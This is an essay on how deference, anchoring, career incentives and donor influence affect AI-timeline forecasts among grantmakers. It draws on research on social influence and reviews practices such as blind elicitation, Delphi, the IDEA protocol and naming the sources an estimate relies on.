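Researchers disagree about this, partly because some measure individuals' accuracy and others measure the accuracy of the group's average. Suppose five colleagues expect transformative AI in 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2051, and it arrives in 2032. Their individual estimates are off by 6.6 years on average, while the average of their estimates, 2037, is five years too late.

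They share their dates, and each moves halfway towards the average. Their new dates are 2033, 2034, 2035.5, 2038.5 and 2044. Individual estimates are now closer, missing by five years on average, but the group's average is still 2037. The gap between the earliest and latest dates has halved, from 22 years to 11, and all five dates are now too late. An outsider would be wrong to take the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty.

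Jan Lorenz and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011. Participants answered factual questions several times, and some could see other people's answers in between. Those participants' estimates converged and they became more confident, but as a group they became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that when most of a crowd starts out wrong in the same direction, sharing estimates can lead it to agree on an answer far from the truth.

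Individuals often benefit from seeing other people's estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions, then twice saw each other's answers and estimated again. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second. This helps someone who has to act on her own estimate, but it doesn't show that the group's average improved.

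Sometimes the average improves too. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that groups became more accurate when everyone had about the same number of contacts. People whose first answers were accurate tended to change them less, so the rest gradually moved towards them. When one person was connected to everybody else, the average moved towards that person's answer, which could make the group less accurate.

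For the five colleagues, the result depends heavily on whom they defer to. The group's average improves from 2037 to 2034 if everyone moves halfway towards the one who said 2031, but worsens to 2044 if they all move halfway towards the one who said 2051.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that whether influence helps depends on how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on who is in contact with whom. This may explain some of the conflicting results. It also means that a funder can't conclude that a well-known forecaster is making its staff's timelines less accurate just because they all listen to her. She may be making them more accurate, and the staff won't know for years.

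The experiments also involved questions with known answers and people who had no history together. Colleagues at a funder, by contrast, know who is senior and who sounds sure. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites earlier work in which people made their predictions worse after learning how confident others were.

### Whom do people in AI safety defer to?

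In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The 91 respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and their own independent impressions, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each at least about twice as popular as anyone below them. Scoring first, second and third choices at three, two and one points changed the order a little but not the general picture.

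Several of these people share sources. Clarke and a collaborator also counted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report as a single Open Philanthropy cluster, because they thought some of the forecasters' views depended on similar assumptions. This grouping was reasonable, since Cotra had taken her range for algorithmic progress partly from Christiano, and most of the pieces in Karnofsky's summary of the evidence came from Open Philanthropy, including bio anchors. If the three forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, someone who deferred to all three would have the equivalent of 1.5 independent opinions.

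One commenter suspected that some of the less popular people on the list themselves deferred to people in the main clusters. If so, there was more deference than the survey showed.

The respondents who named themselves may also have been less independent than they thought. The survey didn't define how much checking a view needs to count as one's own, and readers pointed out that people like to say they have an inside view. One commenter, who couldn't remember their answer, thought they might have claimed an inside view when they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They noticed that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced them more than those forecasters' methods would have if the commenter were seeing the methods for the first time.

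The survey was also open to anyone, so its 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone the staff of a funder. It collected names but not how much weight respondents gave each one, so somebody who moved one year towards Cotra counts the same as somebody who copied her date. People can also rely on the same few experts without agreeing on one date. Kokotajlo expected transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did, so a reader who took both seriously would at least have known that the experts disagreed.

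Nobody appears to have published a similar survey in 2025 or 2026, and the old rankings are probably out of date, partly because Cotra has changed whom she listens to. Around the start of 2025, while still at Open Philanthropy, she wrote on LessWrong that she now deferred heavily on AI timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to engineers at Redwood and METR. She said they understood the conceptual arguments as deeply as she did and had far more practical experience with the best AI systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her work. She was less inclined to defer to employees of AI companies, who she thought had even more experience but were less rigorous about the arguments. Some of them had also predicted AGI too early. Someone who replied to her doubted that the company employees had more experience.

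Deference was only part of the reason. Cotra said her timelines had shortened mainly because of AI's progress on a set of tests for AI agents that she had funded in late 2023 and early 2024. She had expected AI to master them within two to three years, but it was on course to take about half that time.

But she also described some evidence that pointed the other way. She had expected AI agents to book flights and do simple shopping for her, but they still weren't useful to her. She couldn't tell whether this meant progress on tests would be slow to reach the real world, and she largely deferred to the people around her, who thought it didn't matter much. In the cascade model, this kind of evidence gets lost. If ten people in the same circle had all found AI agents disappointing, and each had assumed the others knew better, they could all have ended up with shorter timelines than their combined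 experience supported. Cotra published her doubt, so others could take it into account.

As it turned out, she probably didn't defer too much. Her forecasts for early 2026 still underestimated AI's progress in software engineering. For that kind of work, at least, her colleagues' practical experience seems to have been a better guide than her own trouble with shopping agents.

Cotra's comment matters most to people who used to rely on her. Someone who averages her date with Greenblatt's may think they are consulting two independent experts. Cotra didn't say how much weight she gave his date, but if it made up two thirds of hers, the average would be five sixths Greenblatt's view and one sixth her own. A third opinion from an engineer at METR might add less than it seems if all three rely on METR's measurements.

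## What makes staff agree with their managers, peers and donors?

A grantmaker who moves towards Ajeya Cotra's AI timeline because Cotra has studied the question for longer is responding to evidence. But people also agree with their colleagues for reasons that would apply even if the colleagues knew nothing about the subject. They want to look competent, they adjust what they say to who is listening, they spend meetings discussing what everyone has already read, or they hear a colleague's estimate before they've thought about the question.

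### When nobody can check the answer

Managers usually want their staff to work hard at finding things out. But if the truth won't emerge for years, managers can only compare an employee's answer with their own opinion. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this gives employees an incentive to conform to their manager's opinion, even though the firm only meant to reward effort.

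Suppose a manager thinks better of the grantmaker the closer her AI timeline is to his. If she has no idea what he believes, her best guess at his date is the same as her best guess at the true one. She will do careful research and report what she finds, so the incentive works. The trouble starts when she overhears a hint. Let *a* be the typical error of her own research, *b* the typical error of his date, and *c* the typical error of the hint as a guide to what he thinks. If these errors are independent and she has nothing else to go on, the most accurate forecast gives the hint a weight of

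*a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²),

while the forecast that comes closest to his date gives it a weight of

(*a*² + *b*²) ÷ (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

Suppose an employee's research on AI timelines points to 2040, and she has a hint that her manager's estimate is 2030. If the errors in her research, his estimate and the hint are all the same size, she should answer 2037 to be accurate and 2033 to please him. If she knows his estimate exactly, she should answer 2035 to be accurate and 2030 to please him. She could give that last answer without doing any research, and he would learn nothing from it.

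Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid such incentives, so that workers stay honest. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the model, objects that a boss who wanted independent work would hide his opinion until the last moment and stop his staff from comparing notes, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests they do this because their own bosses would think less of a manager whose team disagreed with him. One reader doubted that yes-men were common, having worked in places where it was more fashionable to disagree with management.

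### Wrong together or wrong alone

Peers can have a similar effect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explains that the key assumption is that able people observe parts of the same truth, while less able people observe unrelated noise. Two able people will therefore tend to agree, so anyone who disagrees with a colleague looks less able.

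Suppose Ana has recommended a grant and Bilal speaks next. Each of them is equally likely to be able or not. Able people all receive the same clue, which is right 75% of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. Years later, everyone finds out whether the grant was a good idea. If observers take both answers at face value, they will give Bilal these chances of being able:

| | Bilal agreed with Ana | Bilal disagreed |
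|---|---|---|
| Ana was right | 64% | 17% |
| Ana was wrong | 50% | 50% |

Bilal has nothing to gain by disagreeing. If he and Ana are both wrong, they share the blame, and he looks no worse than if he had been right on his own. He might therefore copy Ana even if he thought she was probably wrong, whereas in an information cascade he would copy her because he thought she was probably right.

Stock analysts, who forecast company earnings, seem to face this kind of pressure. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Even after allowing for accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less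 likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) likewise found that analysts with more experience and better records were more likely to make bold forecasts, while those who followed many industries were less likely to.

These are correlations, and bold newcomers may have lost their jobs partly for other reasons. Still, companies report their earnings regularly, so a bold analyst soon gets a chance to prove herself, while a grantmaker whose AI timeline differs greatly from her colleagues' may have to wait ten years.

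### Speaking on the record

People may also speak differently when they know who will hear them. Economists had a rare chance to study this at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts all along. It soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Greenspan had feared publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

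Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman after the change. A VoxEU column about their findings describes frequent off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions before 1993, and more prepared statements afterwards.

The economy was changing too, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared how newer and more experienced members responded. Newer members should care more about being observed, since outsiders know less about their ability. The economists used software to identify the topics each member discussed, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately.

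Members prepare in advance for the first part, on the state of the economy. After the change, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in that part than the comparison with experienced members would predict. In the second part, on strategy, which is more spontaneous, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. So they seem to have prepared better and conformed more.

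To see which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced the topics others talked about. Newer members became more influential, particularly over Greenspan, which suggests that their statements contained more information than before. The economists conclude that better preparation was at least as important as conformity. This is some reassurance for a funder that asks staff to put forecasts in writing, although influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

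According to the Cato Institute, the Fed's governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, and the presidents of its regional banks cast 241. Only four of the governors' dissents came after 1993, compared with 72 of the presidents'. Publishing the transcripts can't fully explain why the governors nearly stopped dissenting, because the presidents also knew that people would read them and kept dissenting almost as often as before. Perhaps the presidents find it easier to vote against the chairman because they run banks in other cities.

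### Discussing what everyone already knows

Discussion can lead colleagues to agree even when none of them has a reason to impress anyone. Suppose four grantmakers meet to discuss AI timelines. All four have read METR's latest results, but only one has heard from an engineer whose AI agents keep failing. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, there is a 76% chance that someone will bring up METR's results but only a 30% chance that someone will bring up the engineer.

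Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, puzzles where a group's members have enough information between them to find the best option, but no member could find it alone. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates, one of whom had the most good points. When every student saw all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. The researchers then divided that candidate's good points among the students, so that each saw only a few. The students could still have recovered all the information by talking, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose the best candidate.

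In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that all members had than of the information only one had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. It made no difference whether people talked in person or by computer. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the information that only one member had.

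Most of these groups were assembled for an experiment and given a puzzle with a right answer. Grantmakers know one another and can ask who has talked to an engineer lately. But four grantmakers who already agree on an AI timeline may see no reason to ask.

### Hearing a number too early

Experts are also vulnerable to anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson inspect a house and estimate its value. The agents got the same thick packet of information, except that the asking price and the figures derived from it varied. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The gap between the valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices. For students with no experience of property, the figure was 48%, so expertise helped only a little.

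An asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth, but numbers that are no evidence at all can also affect people's judgments. In a 2006 study, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice so that they always totaled three or nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine.

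If a manager's forecast influenced a grantmaker as much as a suggested price influences an estate agent valuing a house, she would give a date about six years later if her manager said 2045 than if he said 2030. The effect could be larger, because she has much less to go on than an estate agent who can inspect the house. It wouldn't help if her manager sincerely wanted her to disagree with him, because she may be trying to give her own view and still end up near his.

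### A grantmaker's account of the job

There is little direct evidence about how much these pressures matter at Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 a grantmaker on its AI governance team, who signs herself "cb", described the job in a recruiting post. She admitted to being biased, and her manager was among those who commented on a draft, but she was open about the job's drawbacks.

She wrote that feedback on the team's work is slow and very uncertain. A grantmaker can see how her grantees are doing and hear from her manager, her team and others in AI safety. But even the best bets depend on many steps, and it takes years to learn whether they worked. This resembles the situation Prendergast described, because the quickest feedback comes from people whose opinions a grantmaker already knows.

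She also warned that grantmakers' views can stagnate because they have less time than researchers to keep up with new work. The latest thing they have heard on a question may then be a colleague's conclusion. The job can also make people feel like impostors, which may encourage them to defer. Hansen and colleagues describe theories in which people who are unsure of their ability tend to conform, whereas those who are sure of it may exaggerate their disagreements to look clever.

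Access to grant money complicates friendships. A grantmaker may think she is on a friendly walk when the other person is pitching a project. People also judge her opinions more closely and may blame her for the organisation's mistakes, so she may feel that she is on the record even outside work.

The original post also described Open Philanthropy as slower than other AI safety organisations, because busy senior staff had to approve grants. In reply to a reader, cb explained that junior grantmakers had an incentive to make their case easy to follow, so that senior staff wouldn't need to ask for more information. I expect this incentive to favour familiar views, because unusual ones usually take longer to explain. In May 2026 cb marked the section on slowness as no longer accurate, and the incentive may also have weakened.

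Other parts of her account suggest less pressure to agree. She found that colleagues were interested in her views and willing to change their own even when she was very junior, and her manager pushed her not to defer too much. Within a year she had developed and written a call for proposals on evaluating AI systems. She had also made "some really classic blunders" and didn't think they had hurt her standing, which is very different from what happened to the young stock analysts. But someone who had suffered for disagreeing would be unlikely to write a recruiting post, so her experience may be better than average.

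### Is the organisation hard to steer from within?

Staff had argued about this in public in 2023. During a question session, someone who worked on AI policy elsewhere described Open Philanthropy as conservative, biased towards inaction and keen to stay on good terms with AI companies. The critic expected it to be "pretty hard to steer OP from within" because many smart people had apparently tried, senior staff such as Cotra and Luke Muehlhauser had been thinking about the issues for a long time, and a new junior employee was unlikely to change their worldview much. The critic added that this could be wrong.

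A member of the AI governance team who had joined that June disagreed, saying that senior staff had strong opinions in some areas but engaged with junior colleagues and sometimes changed their minds. AI was also changing so fast that the strategy had to change with it, which left whole areas where a new hire could make a difference. The team member also doubted that staff were protecting the status quo, because they had been excited about a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and had spent time finding more signatories.

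Another recent hire said that the critic's picture was "miles away" from the reality, and that the hardest part of starting the job had been how much responsibility it involved. The hire also distinguished a junior employee's chance of changing the organisation's worldview from the experience of trying to change it. The hire said the experience would clearly be positive, because Muehlhauser had been showing that he valued disagreement since before the hire received an offer.

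The critic's claim was mostly about the first question. Neither reply described a case where a junior employee had changed the organisation's position on something big, and the critic didn't describe a failed attempt. Both sides could be right, since a manager can welcome an objection, consider it carefully and remain unconvinced, and he may be right to if he has studied the question for ten years. The two staff members had also joined recently, so they knew how colleagues reacted to disagreement but had had little time to see whether it changed anything.

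### Does the donor influence what staff believe?

Grantmakers have to recommend grants that a donor will accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who knows more about a set of projects than the donor does. The two have almost the same preferences, except that the adviser ignores what the money could do if the donor funded none of the projects. The paper shows that the adviser may recommend whichever project looks better to the donor, even when both of them would prefer the outcome of a different one.

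Suppose a grantmaker can recommend a research programme or an advocacy group. The programme is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, and only she knows which. The advocacy group is worth 4, and the donor could get 4.5 by spending the money elsewhere, so he would always turn the group down. If she recommends the programme whatever it's worth, its average value is 5, so he accepts. She therefore recommends it even when she knows it is worth only 1, although both of them would be better off with the advocacy group.

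So far this concerns only what she recommends. She could still believe, and tell her colleagues, that the advocacy group was better. A more serious worry is that her estimates would gradually change to match the donor's preferences.

The question became pressing in 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and wouldn't enter new causes by default. It didn't plan to fund work on whether digital minds could matter morally, which staff had wanted to explore. Alexander Berger said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up the donors' limited time and attention.

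Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, argued with Muehlhauser about what this meant. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be systematically worse wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions connected with its reputation. He reasoned that Open Philanthropy had to stay "in-sync" with its main donor, and that long, repeated disagreements tend to drive people apart. As an example of the donor's influence, he thought AI policy groups on the political right were much less likely to get funding.

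Muehlhauser agreed that Good Ventures would not fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. But his team had looked for such opportunities for years and regularly recommended them to other donors. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that there weren't enough good projects. Habryka replied that the team didn't know most of the people who could do good work in that area, partly because of earlier choices by the team and the donor.

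They also disagreed about how much the donor mattered. Habryka thought that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and would probably continue to, though he allowed that the share could be much lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, including for his own team. Other donors provided about a fifth of the 2025 total, so in plain dollars Habryka's forecast was too high. (He would count only money that wouldn't have gone to the same projects anyway, which nobody can measure precisely.)

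Muehlhauser's reply covered how much money was available and how much staff disagreed, but it didn't directly address whether their estimates drift. Habryka suggested a plausible mechanism for this but gave no example of an estimate that had moved. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. If staff had written down their views on these areas before 2024, while Good Ventures wasn't open to funding them, and afterwards, Open Philanthropy could check whether their opinions had followed the donor's.

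Employees elsewhere can face stronger pressure. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts' careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when they covered companies whose shares their own firm had underwritten. Those firms stood to make money from favourable forecasts. Good Ventures earns nothing from a particular AI timeline, so any pressure from it probably affects opinions about which projects are respectable more than opinions about timelines.

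In a discussion of the 2024 changes, Dustin Moskovitz told Habryka that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He was relying on Habryka's account of what others felt, so his admission isn't independent confirmation. He hadn't intended the effect and said he would try to reduce it. He also emphasised that many people at Open Philanthropy disagreed with him and hadn't lost their jobs over it.

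### Pressure at other organisations

A funder's opinions can also influence its grantees. Habryka had worked on two programmes that he hoped would bring more donors into the field. By his account, Open Philanthropy declined to fund them and its staff discouraged him several times, partly in casual conversation. He thought it was reasonable for the funder to expect another donor to pay, but said that the discouragement had a bigger effect than the lack of funding. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and agreed that the field had lost valuable time. Habryka wasn't a neutral witness, since he had lost funding for much of his organisation's work.

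At an AI company, an employee may also have a lot of money at stake. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back shares that former employees had already earned. Such an agreement may not change what people believe, but it restricts what they say. A grantmaker who asks former employees about a company's safety work may therefore hear mostly praise, and she can't tell from the praise alone who was free to criticise it.

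## Which working practices keep colleagues from anchoring on each other?

The simplest remedy is for a manager to ask for a grantmaker's view before giving his own. The grantmaker "cb" reports that her manager at Open Philanthropy asked for her take before she could anchor on his or anyone else's, told her when she was deferring too much, and asked her to flag where she was doing it. She believes this has helped her improve a lot.

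If a manager withholds his timeline forecast until a new hire has given hers, she can't anchor on it. She also has less incentive to agree with him just to please him. The practice requires little more than patience from the manager, but the only direct evidence that it worked is the new hire's own account. It doesn't help if she has already read his forecast on a blog. A new hire who feels she must give a date on the spot may also invent one, so the manager should let her say that she doesn't have one yet.

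Open Philanthropy's statement of the qualities it valued in staff covers what should happen after a manager has heard an employee's view and still wants to go ahead. He may ask her to proceed, but they should explicitly agree to disagree, and she shouldn't follow his instructions without flagging her disagreement. Suppose he asks her to write up a grant on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, and she expects it in 2040. If she says nothing, he may take her write-up as a sign that she shares his view. She can avoid this by objecting before she writes it, so that he knows he is relying on his own date.

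The rule covers only assignments, though, and staff aren't assigned views on AI timelines. A staff member can adopt a colleague's AI timeline over lunch without being asked to agree to it. The statement also describes what the organisation wanted, which isn't evidence of how often junior staff spoke up.

### Answering before anyone else has spoken

A team can protect everyone's first answer through *blind elicitation*, in which people answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. The philosopher Toby Ord ran such an exercise in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He asked colleagues to draw a curve showing how likely they thought it was that AGI would exist by each year. In a forum comment collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord reported that the medians of their curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

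The median of these dates is 2034, and it stays there if any one person drops out. Suppose that Ord, whose own median was 2034, had announced it first, and that everyone else had moved 40% of the way towards it, as people do on average in experiments on advice. The dates would have run from 2028 to 2061 instead of 2024 to 2079. The group's median would still have been 2034, so nobody would have noticed that anything was missing. But the colleague whose own date was 2079 would have sounded much less unusual, and the others would have had less reason to ask how that colleague had reached it.

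Ord thinks the forecasts have held up well, but they weren't fully independent, since the participants were colleagues who could have discussed the question for years. Someone else who looked into timelines in 2017 recalls that a couple of leading researchers had been arguing for five-year timelines, and that recent successes in game-playing AI had scared people. A blind exercise only stops participants from influencing each other during the exercise itself. The best time for a funder to ask a new grantmaker for her timelines curve is probably her first week.

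Asking colleagues for a probability curve takes longer than asking for a date, but it can show that two people disagree less than they think. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) warns against reducing wide uncertainty to a single year. One of its examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines but whose 80% range for one AI milestone ran from 2027 to after 2050. A colleague whose median is ten years later might have a curve that mostly overlaps with his.

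An open discussion gives people more to learn from, because they can read each other's reasons and reconsider. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes a public thread where 14 people posted their distributions, and the organisers combined them by weighting each forecast by the votes its comment had received. But a forecast can get votes because it is popular, not only because it is well argued, and if readers vote for dates close to their own, the combined forecast will mostly reflect what they already believed. The participants had also interpreted the question in slightly different ways. Blind elicitation doesn't prevent that, so whoever runs it has to spend time making the question precise.

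### Discussion between two private answers

Colleagues who write down their answers and never discuss them can't correct each other's mistakes. The *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets them exchange views without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts answer again, repeating this for several rounds.

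In an early trial, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the final range was right, so the trial showed only that the method produces agreement.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later studies that used questions with known answers. Delphi groups did better than the plain average of people's separate answers in twelve studies, worse in two and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary face-to-face groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Many participants were students answering factual questions, so this is only moderate support for using Delphi on AI timelines. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts less often when they saw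 others' reasons than when they saw only the group's median, but their changes tended to be improvements. A coordinator who shares people's reasons may therefore get more accurate forecasts, even if the group agrees less.

Anonymous answers let junior participants disagree without being identified and senior ones change their minds without embarrassment. An experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues shows how much names can matter. They sent many reviewers the same paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. More than 20% of reviewers recommended accepting it when they saw only the laureate's name, compared with less than 2% when they saw only the junior researcher's. Anonymity offers less protection in a team of five, where everyone can guess who gave a forecast as late as 2079.

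The *IDEA protocol* is a newer version that adds a real conversation. The letters stand for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group talks about why they differ and whether everyone understood the question in the same way.
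3. **Estimate.** Each person privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator averages the second answers. Nobody has to agree with the result.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested a method in which people make estimates, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. They split 76 people into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 quantities, such as measurements of the Great Barrier Reef's condition, and later compared the predictions with the results. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers. The second answers were also better than the first, partly because discussion had cleared up ambiguous wording.

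It matters that the facilitator averages the estimates, because people who have formed their own estimate usually move too little when they hear someone else's. A team that protects everyone's first answer may therefore replace anchoring with stubbornness. Averaging makes that stubbornness less of a problem, since the team can act on 2035 even if one member stays at 2040.

Even a long and careful process may not lead people to agree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took 169 forecasters through four stages over four months. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it rewarded them for writing rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the median AI expert still gave about a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. A funder hoping for one number wouldn't have got it,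 but it would have learned that the disagreement wasn't due to a lack of discussion.

### What happens when grant reviewers see other scores

Reviewing grants is closer to a grantmaker's job than predicting the condition of a reef. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, describes a field experiment on grant reviewers. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools evaluated 47 early-stage research proposals. They first scored the proposals independently. They could then revise their scores after seeing others that the experimenters had invented and attributed to anonymous reviewers in the same or another discipline.

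Reviewers changed their scores a little under half the time. Women did so 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers 24% less often than everyone else. Marginal Revolution's answer to the question in its title was "Not so much", but the experiment can't show whether the reviewers listened too little. They didn't know the scores were fake, and moving towards an equally qualified stranger's score is often sensible. The differences between reviewers are more worrying for a committee. If very highly cited researchers keep their scores while others move towards them, the final average gives those researchers' opinions too much weight, unless they are better judges of proposals.

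Jacqueline Lane and some of the same researchers then analysed two grant competitions in which 369 evaluators reviewed 97 projects competing for more than $250,000 in awards. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. According to a passage about such results on the management professor Michael Roberto's blog, reviewers who saw higher or similar scores left shorter comments, about their confidence or about being consistent with the others. Seeing lower scores made them think about the proposal's weaknesses.

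Suppose two reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10 and split on another, giving it a 9 and a 5, so both proposals average 7. The reviewers then see each other's scores. The one who gave the 9 lowers it by a full point, but the one who gave the 5 raises it by only half a point. The second proposal now averages 6.75 and loses to the first, which neither reviewer loved. A funder willing to accept many failures for an occasional huge success should dislike this result. To guard against it, the funder can keep the first scores and ask the more enthusiastic reviewer to make her case before anyone revises.

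*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews randomised experiments in real peer review at journals, conferences and funding agencies. The experiments clearly show that changing the process alters how reviewers behave, and sometimes their scores and decisions. Boudreau found less evidence that the changes improved reviewers' judgements, and very little research on how best to combine individual reviews into a decision. Peer review also seemed more reliable for rejecting weak proposals than for ranking strong ones. If that is true of AI safety grants too, averaging scores will help a committee least when it is choosing between good proposals.

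### Saying where a number came from

Once colleagues know each other's timelines, they can no longer answer blind, but they can still say where their own estimates come from. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke, who later ran the survey on whom people defer to, advises people to name the person they rely on instead of just saying "median 2040". In one of his sample answers, the speaker put her own numbers into the bio anchors model after half an hour's thought, got 2030, and doesn't know whether she accepts the model's assumptions. Another speaker defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. A third has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust. Clarke also suggests asking other people how they arrived at their timelines.

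A reader of his post described what happens without labels. In 2018, more than a dozen people told this reader that AI would soon pass a certain milestone. When the reader asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader talked to a couple of those people, who had got the view from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI did pass the milestone about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis had worked. But anyone who had treated these as a dozen independent forecasts would have been far too confident in the prediction.

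Labels address double counting. Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants could avoid it once they noticed that their sources overlapped, and a label makes the overlap easy to notice. This is only indirect evidence that labels work, but they add just a few seconds to a conversation, and perhaps some embarrassment.

People can sincerely mislabel their views, since those who hear good technical reasons often don't notice that they are still deferring. Another reader pointed out that the speaker also chose which reasons to mention and may have left out the best objections. So it helps to say where the arguments came from as well as the date. For example, "I find the time-horizon trend convincing, and I heard about it from my manager" is more informative than either half alone.

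Luke Muehlhauser recommends a similar practice for written work in *Reasoning Transparency*, a 2017 essay he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He suggests that writers open with a summary of their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has. That support might be a careful study of the evidence, a skim of a few papers, the word of an expert the writer can't assess, or a hunch. An approver who reads "I believe this because METR's staff told me so" knows to call somebody other than METR. Writing this way is slow, and a document full of caveats is tiring to read, so the practice suits a strategy paper better than a routine grant renewal.

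Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher Cotra said she now defers to, also says whether his forecasts include deference to others. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He explained in a footnote that he usually states probabilities close to his view before deference, to avoid cascades. Deferring would make his distribution a bit wider and his median later. He thought the difference was small, and he found the two views hard to separate because his own view came from talking to so many people.

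The footnote is essential because a reader who missed it might assume he had already allowed for the experts who disagree with him, and so not do it herself. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI timelines, is reluctant to give probabilities at all, partly because he thinks they feed cascades and hide the useful models behind them. A grantmaker can't avoid probabilities altogether, because somebody has to decide whether a four-year programme will finish in time.

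### Real and assigned dissent

If everyone in a team gives a similar date, a manager may ask someone to argue against it. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

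Perhaps it's easy to dismiss someone who will drop her objections when the meeting ends. Colleagues have to answer someone who believes her objections, and the risk she takes by speaking shows that she takes her argument seriously.

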